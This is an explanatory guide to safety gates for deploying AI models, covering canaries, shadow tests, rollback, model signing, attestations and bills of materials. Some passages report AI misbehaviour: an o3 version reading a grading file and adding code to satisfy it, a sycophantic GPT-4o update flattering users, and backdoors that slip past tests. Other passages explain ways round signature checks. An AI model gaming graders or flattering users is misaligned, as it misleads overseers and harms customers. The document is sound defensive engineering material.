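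Companies can remove the more obvious clues that a case is a test. Dummy customers need plausible names, untidy balances and a history of transactions. The rubric and grading code should be stored where the candidate can't read them, because one o3 version found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code to satisfy it. The bank could also run the same cases twice, once with realistic records and once with records clearly marked as test data. If the assistant does better on the marked ones, its scores depend partly on recognising the test.

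## Checks during rollout

Live customers create situations that a test set lacks. ZenML's *Building an Evaluation-First Culture for Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Uber team, describes a ride-booking voice agent that scored above 95% offline. In production, its conversations took far more turns than expected, so the team read the logs. In one conversation, a customer was booking a ride to San Francisco airport when somebody in the background said they wanted pizza, and the agent began rerouting the trip to nearby pizza restaurants.

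Other failures occur only under conditions that test environments rarely reproduce. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to its programming assistant that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff had all missed the bug. It appeared only after a conversation had been idle for more than an hour, so a test suite that finishes each conversation in minutes would not trigger it.

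Companies keep testing a candidate model during its release. It first runs in a shadow test, where no customer receives its answers, then in a canary on a small share of traffic, then on larger shares. It must pass a gate to move from each stage to the next, and a failure during the canary or later triggers an automatic rollback.

### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, the baseline answers every customer while the system sends copies of some or all requests to the candidate and logs the candidate's replies. The gate can then compare the two versions on identical requests. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes shadow tests lasting days or weeks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow tests for high-risk uses in clinical and research software because the company can assess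 accuracy and safety without risk to patients.

Shadow testing works best for models that make one prediction per request. An agent that acts through tools could do damage during a shadow test. If the bank's shadow assistant could reach the payment system, a customer who asked for one transfer might get two. The bank has to replace every tool that changes something with a harmless stand-in, so the shadow test doesn't exercise the real tool.

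Conversations are also hard to replay from the log, because the customer's second message responds to the baseline's first answer. If the candidate would have asked for a date of birth instead, the log contains no reply to that question. The bank can still use the log to test the candidate on single turns, given the conversation up to that point, but not on a whole conversation.

*Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash tests its ordering assistant. An LLM plays the shopper, and the test system returns recorded replies instead of live tool results, so every run starts with the same order history and stock. A full test has 50 scenarios with eight trials each and takes about 20 minutes to generate, compared with more than six hours by hand.

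DoorDash used this system when it considered replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores dropped sharply at first because the new model formatted some tool inputs differently and the prompts relied on the old model's behavior. After DoorDash fixed these problems, the scores matched, and it made the switch. Response times fell by 35% with no loss on its live quality measures. DoorDash could make the comparison because it grades about 2,000 live sessions a day with the same rubric and grader that it uses offline.

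Simulated customers are less useful for testing when they behave less like real ones. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, conference notes from 2026, reports that Lyft tested an agent on simulated riders who were too polite, patient and detailed. The agent did poorly with real riders, who were impatient and answered in one or two words.

### Canaries and control groups

A canary exposes customers to the new version, so it starts with a small share of traffic. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version that fails 20% of its requests but receives 5% of traffic raises the error rate of the whole service to just 1%. The small share limits the damage but also makes the fault easy to miss on a chart of the whole service, so the gate has to measure each version separately.

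The gate also needs something to compare the canary with. Suppose the bank's assistant times out on 1% of requests overnight and 4% on Monday mornings, when use is heaviest. With a fixed limit of 3%, the gate would block even an unchanged copy of the baseline on a Monday morning. Overnight, it would promote a candidate that times out twice as often as the baseline. A control group of customers who still use the baseline during the same hours prevents both errors, because changes in load affect both groups. Comparing the candidate with the baseline's results from an earlier period doesn't account for those changes. Google warns that a team releasing on a Monday might compare a working day with a weekend.

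The control should also match the canary in start time, size and amount of traffic. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for users of an open-source deployment tool, recommends using a fresh copy of the current version as the control rather than the existing production servers. Those servers have been running for longer, so their caches are full and their memory use differs. For a chatbot, the team should also keep each customer in one group throughout, because an answer from the canary can change what the customer asks next.

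Comparison with a control group can't reveal a problem that affects both versions. If the supplier changes the rented model during the canary, both groups may get worse together and the comparison will look fine. Google therefore recommends also setting absolute limits, just as tests before release use a floor as well as a non-regression margin.

Google has automated the pass-fail decision for canaries in a service that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that the deployment tool specifies the canary processes, the control processes, and the period to compare. For each measure, the service runs a statistical test to determine whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. If any check fails, the canary fails. If the service can't get the data, it returns "none".

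If the bank gets a "none" and the verdict doesn't return quickly, rolling back the canary is safer than holding it where it is. Holding it would fail closed, but would leave some customers with a version that nobody is checking.

Davidovič and Beyer also report that relative comparisons work very badly for measures that are usually zero. A leak rate is usually zero, so one confirmed leak should act as a veto and end the canary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests leakage alerts and unusual patterns of tool calls as rollback triggers for agents. Google's service also learns from past results which differences are normal. If someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually stops flagging the danger, so a bank should not apply this kind of learning to its vetoes.

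Spinnaker's guide suggests starting with a three-hour canary, which suits a busy website and measures such as response time. If the bank's assistant receives 50,000 requests a day, a 1% canary would handle about 60 in three hours. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failed answers from 2% to 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the canary and its comparison group would each need about 3,000 requests, which would take six days. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests exposing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which would give the bank between 2,500 and 10,000 requests.

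Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, and Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 shows why. The deletion bug was one of three changes that made its programming assistant worse. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

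Evidence that canaries prevent ordinary outages comes mostly from companies' own estimates. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer believe that Google's canary service has prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they found this very hard to measure. They considered deliberately ignoring some failures to see what happened, but decided that even this wouldn't give a clear answer.

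### Uber's deployment safety system

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) describes how Uber combines these checks. The company's machine-learning platform supports more than 400 active uses and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak. Teams retrain many of the models daily or weekly.

The platform first records the average, the percentiles and the share of missing values for each numeric input in the training data. In production, it compares live inputs with these and other baselines to detect drift, a change in the data since training. For instance, if another system began sending distances in metres instead of kilometres, the average would rise a thousandfold and trigger an alert, even though every prediction request still succeeded.

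A new model must then pass a test on historical production data. When Uber published the account, more than 75% of critical online use cases included shadow tests, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of 2025. The fully automatic version of these tests mainly checks for drift in the predictions, while teams with more complicated rules can write their own checks. Next, the model serves a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold, the platform automatically restores the last good version.

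Uber also gives each family of models a deployment safety score, which combines four measures of coverage:

- the share of production models that have had an offline evaluation in the last 30 days;
- the share of production deployments that went through a shadow test on live traffic;
- the share of the code that unit tests exercise;
- the share of production models with active monitoring and alerts.

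All four components of Uber's score measure whether safeguards exist, not whether the model behaves safely. Uber says the score tracks "whether the right guardrails are in place", and it has a separate score for accuracy and drift. But a manager could easily misread a high "safety score" as evidence that the model behaves safely. A model with full coverage could still treat one group of riders badly if none of its tests checked for that. Uber also gives full shadow-test credit to teams that run their own experiments on business measures such as conversion rate, which may not measure harm at all.

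The company reports that regressions that once lasted for days now surface within hours. It doesn't say how many releases the system has stopped or rolled back, or how many of those decisions were right.

The automatic rollback triggers would probably not have caught the pizza problem, because a trip can be wrongly rerouted without causing an error or a delay. The number of turns pointed to the problem. In the 2025 account, Uber said it was extending its safety practices to generative applications and agents, for which it also wants to track policy compliance, relevance and hallucination rates.

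### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world, even though an automated validator had passed the file. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of machines crashed.

The fault dated from February, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That month the company gave its sensor, the program that runs on customers' machines, a new way to detect attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. None of the tests exposed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first several updates released to customers also used wildcards there and worked.

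The July file contained a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and passed it. When the sensor applied the rule, it looked for a 21st value that didn't exist, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

The validator had compared the file with a description of the program instead of running it in the program. The bank would make the same mistake if it checked its assistant's tool calls against an outdated written specification of the account system. The earlier successful updates were also poor evidence, because none had used the field that failed.

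CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, so the fault reached machines everywhere at once. A canary release to even a few hundred varied machines would very probably have caught it, since a crash is immediate and obvious. The company now releases files to a canary group first and then to successively wider groups, waiting at each step to collect data. It also tests every new rule individually and lets customers choose when to receive updates.

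### Harm that a canary misses

Many safety failures are neither immediate nor obvious. Suppose the candidate gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in 100,000, and the bank runs its canary at 10% of traffic for two days, or 10,000 requests. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

So the canary will contain no harmful answer about nine times out of ten. After full release, the assistant will give a harmful answer every two days on average. The table shows how quickly the chance of seeing a failure in a canary of this size drops as failures become rarer.

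| Harmful answers | Chance of at least one in 10,000 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million |

At 1% of traffic, the bank would need 600 days to collect 300,000 requests. A shadow test on all traffic would need six days and expose no customers. The shadow test is therefore better for detecting rare harm in single answers, though the bank must pay for a second answer to every request.

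The real odds are lower than the table suggests. Harmful answers tend to cluster, because one determined attacker may cause several, and a canary that doesn't include that attacker will miss them all. A person or an automated grader also has to notice the harm. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, gives a simplified example based on work at Airbnb in which a team checks 5% of live traffic each day. If the bank checked only 5% of its canary, the chance of examining a one-in-100,000 failure would fall from 9.5% to 0.5%. Checking everything is expensive, and a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 requests. The gate couldn't roll back on every flag, so people would have to review the flags.

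Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An LLM that answers a request safely once might still answer it harmfully one time in a thousand, so they estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the expected highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

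Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of an unsafe response to the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those after release, so requests copied from live traffic would suit it better than invented ones. In most of their experiments, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. A company whose supplier hides these probabilities would have to estimate them by sending each request many times.

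Some harm is common but doesn't appear in the measures the gate uses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The small number of users who first tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this was the wrong decision. The bank could easily make the same mistake. Customers might prefer an assistant that tells them which fund to buy, so satisfaction scores could rise because of the behaviour the gate is supposed to stop. Any losses would appear months after the canary had ended.

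### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes which version answers later requests, but it does not undo emails or payments an agent has already sent, or a fund purchase a customer has made on the assistant's advice.

Restoring the old version can take time. OpenAI completed its release on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday and needed about 24 hours to finish without causing new problems. CrowdStrike's customers waited longer, because a machine that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online.

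*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model can depend on particular data transformations and search indexes, so a team returning to an old version has to restore those too. If the bank rebuilt its document index for the candidate and then restored only the prompt, it would be running the old prompt with the new index, a combination it had never tested. Notes that the candidate saved about customers create a similar problem, because the baseline will read them in later conversations.

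To repair the damage, the bank has to know what the candidate did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the model, prompt and tool versions for each run, along with every tool call and its result. With these records, the bank can list the payments the candidate made and contact the affected customers.

The bank should restrict such actions until it has some evidence that the candidate can be trusted with them. In the first stage of the canary, the assistant could look up information and draft emails, but staff would send the emails and approve any payments. This stage provides little evidence about how the assistant will handle payments without supervision, so unsupervised payments need a separate canary, with limits enforced by ordinary code outside the model. If the bank allows 100 payments of at most £50 before the next verdict, the assistant can misdirect no more than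 £5,000.

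## Signatures and attestations

A test result applies only to the exact files tested, and different files can reach production even without an attack. A deployment script might fetch whatever version the registry labels "latest" after a colleague has moved that label, or an engineer might correct a setting directly on the server. Someone with access to the storage could also swap the files on purpose.

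The bank's customer assistant runs on a rented model, so the bank never holds the model's files. Suppose the bank also runs a small open-weight model on its own servers to screen customers' messages for signs of fraud. The bank has fine-tuned and tested this model, and now wants its production servers to load only the files it tested.

### Signing a model

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. With SHA-256, the usual choice, the digest is 256 bits long. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest.

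A model is a folder of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the contents of the signature file, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) works through an example. The procedure has five steps:

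1. Hash every file in the folder.
2. List each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key.
4. Save the manifest and signature together in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. Before loading the model, hash the files again, compare the digests with the manifest, and check the signature.

Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model in this way and verified it successfully. After Red Hat deleted one configuration file, the same check failed.

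One signature over the whole list of files is safer than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing only the weights is worse because it leaves everything else in the release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model. Signing and checking the entire bundle would prevent this attack, but open model hubs rarely do so.

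### Keys and identities

In traditional signing, the signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signature. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the owner's name. The signer also has to make the public key easy to find, as *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) points out. Managing keys was the most common difficulty in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), where 10 of 18 practitioners raised it.

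Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a proof of identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The training pipeline obtains an identity token from a login provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for a few minutes. The pipeline signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and can then discard the key. The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so anyone can still verify the model years later.

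The log also helps to expose misuse. If an insider signs a rogue model in the bank's name, the bank can find the entry, but only if someone checks the log.

Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate, so a valid signature means little unless the verifier specifies the expected signer. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models specify an IBM email address and IBM's login service. When a pipeline does the signing, the signer's identity usually consists of the code repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag that the workflow ran from.

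Specifying that identity too narrowly causes false alarms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, studied software packages with at least two releases signed this way. A rule that compared the full identity between releases would have raised an alert on 75.8% of them, largely because the branch or tag had changed. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. The bank can require a particular repository and workflow file and accept any release tag. It should then restrict who may create tags, because a tag on an altered copy of the workflow would also match.

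### Refusing an unverified model

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the Model Validation Operator, which automatically checks a model's signature before the model starts. Kubernetes runs programs in groups called pods. A team labels each pod that needs a verified model and specifies where the model and its signature are stored and who should have signed the model. When Kubernetes receives a request to create a labelled pod, the operator adds a small program that must verify the files before the model server can start. If verification fails, the program exits with an error and the server never starts.

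A pod without the label skips the check, so the bank would need another rule to refuse unlabelled model servers. If the operator is down when the request arrives and the cluster fails open, as Gatekeeper does by default, the pod starts without the extra program. Sigstore still describes the tool as alpha.

Many policy checks on Kubernetes inspect only the request to create a pod. This is enough when the model is packaged as a container image and the request contains the image's digest. But serving systems commonly download the weights from storage after the request has been approved (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*), so a check on the request can't inspect them.

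Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, has proposed verifying model files in the component that downloads them. The design stops the pod if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashes. If missing signatures were allowed, an attacker who controls the storage could get past the check by deleting the signature file. KServe's community is still reviewing the proposal.

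A company under heavy load may be tempted to switch off a slow check. Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing added for 140 gigabytes of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the total time. Hashing them afterwards raised the total from 37 minutes to 57, because the machine had to read the files back from disk.

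The check runs only once. Another program in the same pod could change the files afterwards, and if only the model server restarts, it loads the changed files without a new check.

### A signed test result

The signature on a model shows who published it. To show that the model also passed a gate, the bank needs an attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. The common format comes from the in-toto project. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarises a statement in this format as having one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. Each subject identifies an artifact, the predicate type specifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim.

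One well-known kind of claim is build provenance under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for grading how securely a team builds its software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of a provenance record as the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, and the digests of the dependencies. This record helps the bank trace how an artifact was built but doesn't show how the artifact performed.

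For performance, in-toto has a test-result predicate. It has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link to the details, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. The bank's evaluation pipeline could sign a statement like this one, with shortened digests and a simplified type name:

```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "fraud-screener", "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c..."}}
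  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "safety-suite-v14", "digest": {"sha256": "41be..."}},
      {"name": "release-rule",     "digest": {"sha256": "c07a..."}}
    ],
    "passedTests": ["leaks", "pass_rate"],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

Because the model is a folder, the subject contains the digest of its manifest, which covers every file. The predicate has no date field, so the bank can either take the date from the log entry or define its own predicate type with fields for the date, the scores and the number of completed test cases.

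The production cluster then refuses to start the model unless it finds an attestation that meets all of these conditions:

- the subject's digest matches the files that the server is about to load;
- the signature belongs to the evaluation pipeline;
- the result is a pass;
- the digests of the test suite and release rule are on the bank's approved list;
- the test took place within, say, the last 90 days.

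Without the condition on the signer, a developer could sign a pass for their own model. The approved list prevents anyone from using a pass earned on a quick ten-case check or a suite the bank has since replaced.

Kubernetes starts new pods whenever traffic rises or a machine fails. If the date limit applies each time, an expired attestation could stop the bank from replacing a crashed copy of a model already in production or rolling back to an earlier version. To avoid this, the bank can apply the limit only at promotion, or rerun the suite on a schedule for every version it might still need.

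Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an earlier release whose signature is still valid, perhaps one with a known flaw. That release may also have a genuine pass from the safety gate. To prevent the swap, the deployment request should specify the exact digest, and the bank should withdraw approval of versions it no longer trusts.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader gate of this kind. It would verify signed claims about a model's training, such as the data and code used, and about its release, including security scans and a summary of evaluations. The gate would then allow, block or quarantine the artifact. Quarantine suits models from outside the company, which often arrive without signed evidence. The paper includes a plan for evaluating the gate but no results.

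### What the check stops

The table applies the bank's rule to some attacks and mistakes.

| What happens | Does the cluster refuse the model? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a file after the tests | Yes, because the digest differs |
| A script deploys a version that skipped the tests | Yes, because it has no attestation |
| A developer signs a pass for their own model | Yes, because the signer is wrong |
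| A script deploys an older version that passed | Only if the date limit or approved digest excludes it |
| An attacker controls the evaluation pipeline | No, because the attacker can sign a false pass |
| The tests missed a harmful behaviour | No, because the pass is genuine |

Among the malicious JavaScript packages that Santos-Grueiro counted, attackers published 119 versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishing systems. The bank should therefore protect its evaluation pipeline as carefully as its production servers. Developers who submit candidates should not be able to edit the pipeline's workflow.

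A signature shows where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Evidence that the model is safe has to come from the tests. Tan and colleagues use the example of a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. A test suite that doesn't contain the trigger will pass the model, and the attestation will accurately record that pass.

Provenance can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the pipeline. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) reports packages whose provenance named the wrong version of the source code. Their release workflows had edited the source and saved the change before publishing, but the provenance recorded the version that had started the workflow. The bank's pipeline would produce a similar error if it inserted the production settings after the tests and then signed the finished bundle. It should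 calculate the bundle's digest before testing and leave the bundle unchanged afterwards.

### Converted models

Companies that run open models often use quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization produces a new file that the original developer's signature doesn't cover. A third party often does the conversion and can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made the file, and a dishonest converter could sign a model it had altered.

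An outsider can check a conversion by repeating it and comparing the results byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. None recorded everything this check requires. The main omission was the build environment, such as the conversion software's compiler settings. The file format has no field for the build environment.

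Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly on one common type of processor.

The bank can avoid much of this problem by doing its own quantization, then testing and signing the quantized file. It should test that file even if it trusts the conversion, because attackers can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly after ordinary quantization. Tests on the original would miss the harm.

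### Hosted models, prompts and documents

The customer assistant is harder to cover because its model stays on the supplier's servers, so the bank has no file to hash. Some suppliers sign parts of their output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning its models return so that its own service can later confirm that Claude produced it. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and extends it to tool calls. These signatures let the supplier detect tampering, but they don't let outsiders verify where the output came from or give the bank a digest of the model it tested.

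An attestation for the assistant can identify the model only by the supplier's name for it, but can include digests of everything the bank controls, from the system prompt to the tool descriptions. If the supplier changes the model under the same name, all the digests will match, so the bank still needs its scheduled tests.

The digests are useful only if the assistant runs on the files they describe. A prompt kept in a database can bypass the signed bundle, as it can bypass the tests on a pull request, unless the application refuses any prompt whose digest is not in the attestation. The same check works for tool descriptions, but it can't detect when another company changes how its tool behaves without changing the description.

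The bank's documents change between releases, so it is more practical to leave them out of the main attestation and give each day's collection its own. If the bank signed the whole collection only with each release, the assistant would quote old interest rates until the next one. Before each daily attestation, a quick gate could check the new documents for hidden instructions and personal data.

### How often people sign and check

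NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and customers can verify a download with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA's instructions tell customers to download that certificate from the catalogue's server. An attacker who controlled the server could replace both the model and the certificate, so a careful customer would keep a trusted copy of the certificate.

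Other projects are at an earlier stage. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically uses the uploader's identity to sign each model on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. IBM still labels signing for its Granite models experimental. In July 2026, OpenSSF was asking for volunteers to help different signature formats converge (*Signing the Future*, 2026).

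The broadest count of signatures predates OMS. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) measured how many items published in 2023 were signed and how many of the signatures were valid.

| Registry | What people sign | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
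| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to model repositories | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, 296 of about two million changes had valid signatures. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) had earlier found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories. Each signature covers an individual change, so even a valid one doesn't show that the complete model is intact.

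Schorlemmer and colleagues studied four registries, of which only Maven Central required signatures. They found no increase in signing after well-known attacks or new government recommendations, so a company that wants signed models should have its pipeline sign them automatically. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its dedicated signing tool doesn't let anyone upload one. On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of signature failures involved public keys, which were often missing or expired. Sigstore's short-lived keys should prevent many of these failures.

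Attestations are more recent and still uncommon. Solarin and colleagues found them on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four registries in 2026. They also tried to rebuild packages from source and compare the results with the published versions. Packages with recorded provenance matched more often, but mostly because the projects that publish provenance have better build practices. The provenance itself raised the share of verified packages by at most 3.6 percentage points.

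Few people seem to check signatures. All 18 practitioners in the 2024 interview study said their teams sign finished products. Only two, both from the same organisation, said they verify build signatures before deployment, and three said they verify signatures on third-party components. One said that if a colleague stopped signing code changes, "I don't think much would really happen." Many participants worked on security tools, so ordinary companies may check even less often. The study covers software in general, so a survey of companies that deploy models could give different figures.

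### A provenance check in use

pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, provides evidence on what happens when such a check blocks releases. In November 2025 it added an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. The idea is that an attacker with a stolen password often uploads a package by hand, without the attestation that the project's pipeline normally adds.

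Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. It blocked 1.6% of the popular installs and 7.6% of the others. Most of these failures came from maintainers who had published fixes for older versions by hand. One legitimate security fix to the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned on the rule, 37.1% had exempted at least one release from it.

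The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from 12 incidents. The attackers already had enough access to add evidence that would have got 15 of those 17 through. A strict one-day wait before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, because registries usually removed them within hours.

The bank's own rule should cause fewer false blocks because it specifies the required signer in advance rather than relying on a standard inferred from past releases. A short waiting period for outside models and components is easy to add, but it delays urgent fixes.

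### Starting in advisory mode

A company that suddenly starts refusing unsigned models may stop services whose teams have never set up signing. To avoid this, it can first run the gate in advisory mode, which reports failures but blocks nothing. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes this approach for agent cards, files that describe an AI agent to other agents. In what Red Hat calls audit mode, the software checks each signature, logs any failure and shows it in the card's status, but still lets the card become active. Once a team's pipelines sign reliably, the team turns off audit mode, and a card whose signature fails can no longer become active. The software is experimental and not a supported Red Hat product.

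Even after that switch, Red Hat's software accepts unsigned cards. This keeps older pipelines working, but an attacker can strip the signature from an altered card and have it accepted. The migration is complete only when the software refuses unsigned cards too.

Kliukovkin proposes a similar mode for models and describes it as a temporary stage that provides no protection. A company can turn on blocking for one team at a time, and only the cluster's administrators can relax the rule. The bank should set an end date for advisory mode at the start, because reports that block nothing are easy to ignore. Before relying on the check, the bank should test that the cluster blocks attempts to start a model with one altered byte, a model without an attestation, and a model with a pass signed by a developer.

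## Bills of materials and vulnerability thresholds

A signature shows that nobody has changed a bundle of files, but it doesn't show what the bundle contains. The bank's fraud screener might depend on 300 open-source libraries, and a security flaw in any of them could let an attacker in. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components. Companies typically use it to find known flaws, and a gate can block a release that contains a serious one. These vulnerability gates are older than gates on model behaviour, so researchers know more about how their thresholds go wrong.

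### From a list to a verdict

A program called a generator reads the project's files and lists each component's name, version and identifier. A scanner then looks up every component in databases of known vulnerabilities. Most entries have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Finally, the gate applies a rule, such as blocking any release that contains a flaw scored 7.0 or higher, the range that CVSS labels high or critical.

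An unchanged candidate that passes on Monday will fail on Tuesday if someone publishes a serious flaw in one of its libraries overnight. The baseline probably uses the same library, so blocking the candidate leaves customers exposed to the flaw and may hold back other repairs. The bank can block a candidate only for flaws it adds, and set a repair deadline for flaws that both versions share. It also needs to rescan the SBOMs of versions already in production, because no commit will trigger the gate when a new flaw is published.

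### The 2026 guidelines

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes what any SBOM should contain. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued it in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations from around the world, replacing a US list from 2021. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the tool that made it, and the author's signature.

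The 2021 list required only top-level dependencies. The new one covers every component, including components of components, so that recipients can check whether the SBOM lists a part with a new flaw and, if it doesn't, conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. Whoever writes the SBOM should also mark missing information as either unknown or withheld.

CISA's document applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. For those it refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The G7 document lists 50 elements in seven clusters:

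- metadata about the SBOM itself;
- the system as a whole, including its components, data flows and intended use;
- the models, including their origin, licence, training and hash values;
- the datasets, including their source and sensitivity;
- the infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware needed to run the system;
- security properties, such as controls and certifications;
- performance indicators, such as robustness scores and uptime.

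Neither document requires an SBOM to list the system prompt. CISA allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, and none of the G7 elements mentions the prompt. When the bank rewords its prompt, the candidate's SBOM could therefore match the baseline's except for the version number and date. The bank can avoid this by listing the prompt as a component with its own hash.

The G7 elements are voluntary, and CISA's document creates no new requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm briefing, contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will be binding once in effect, and suggests that the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

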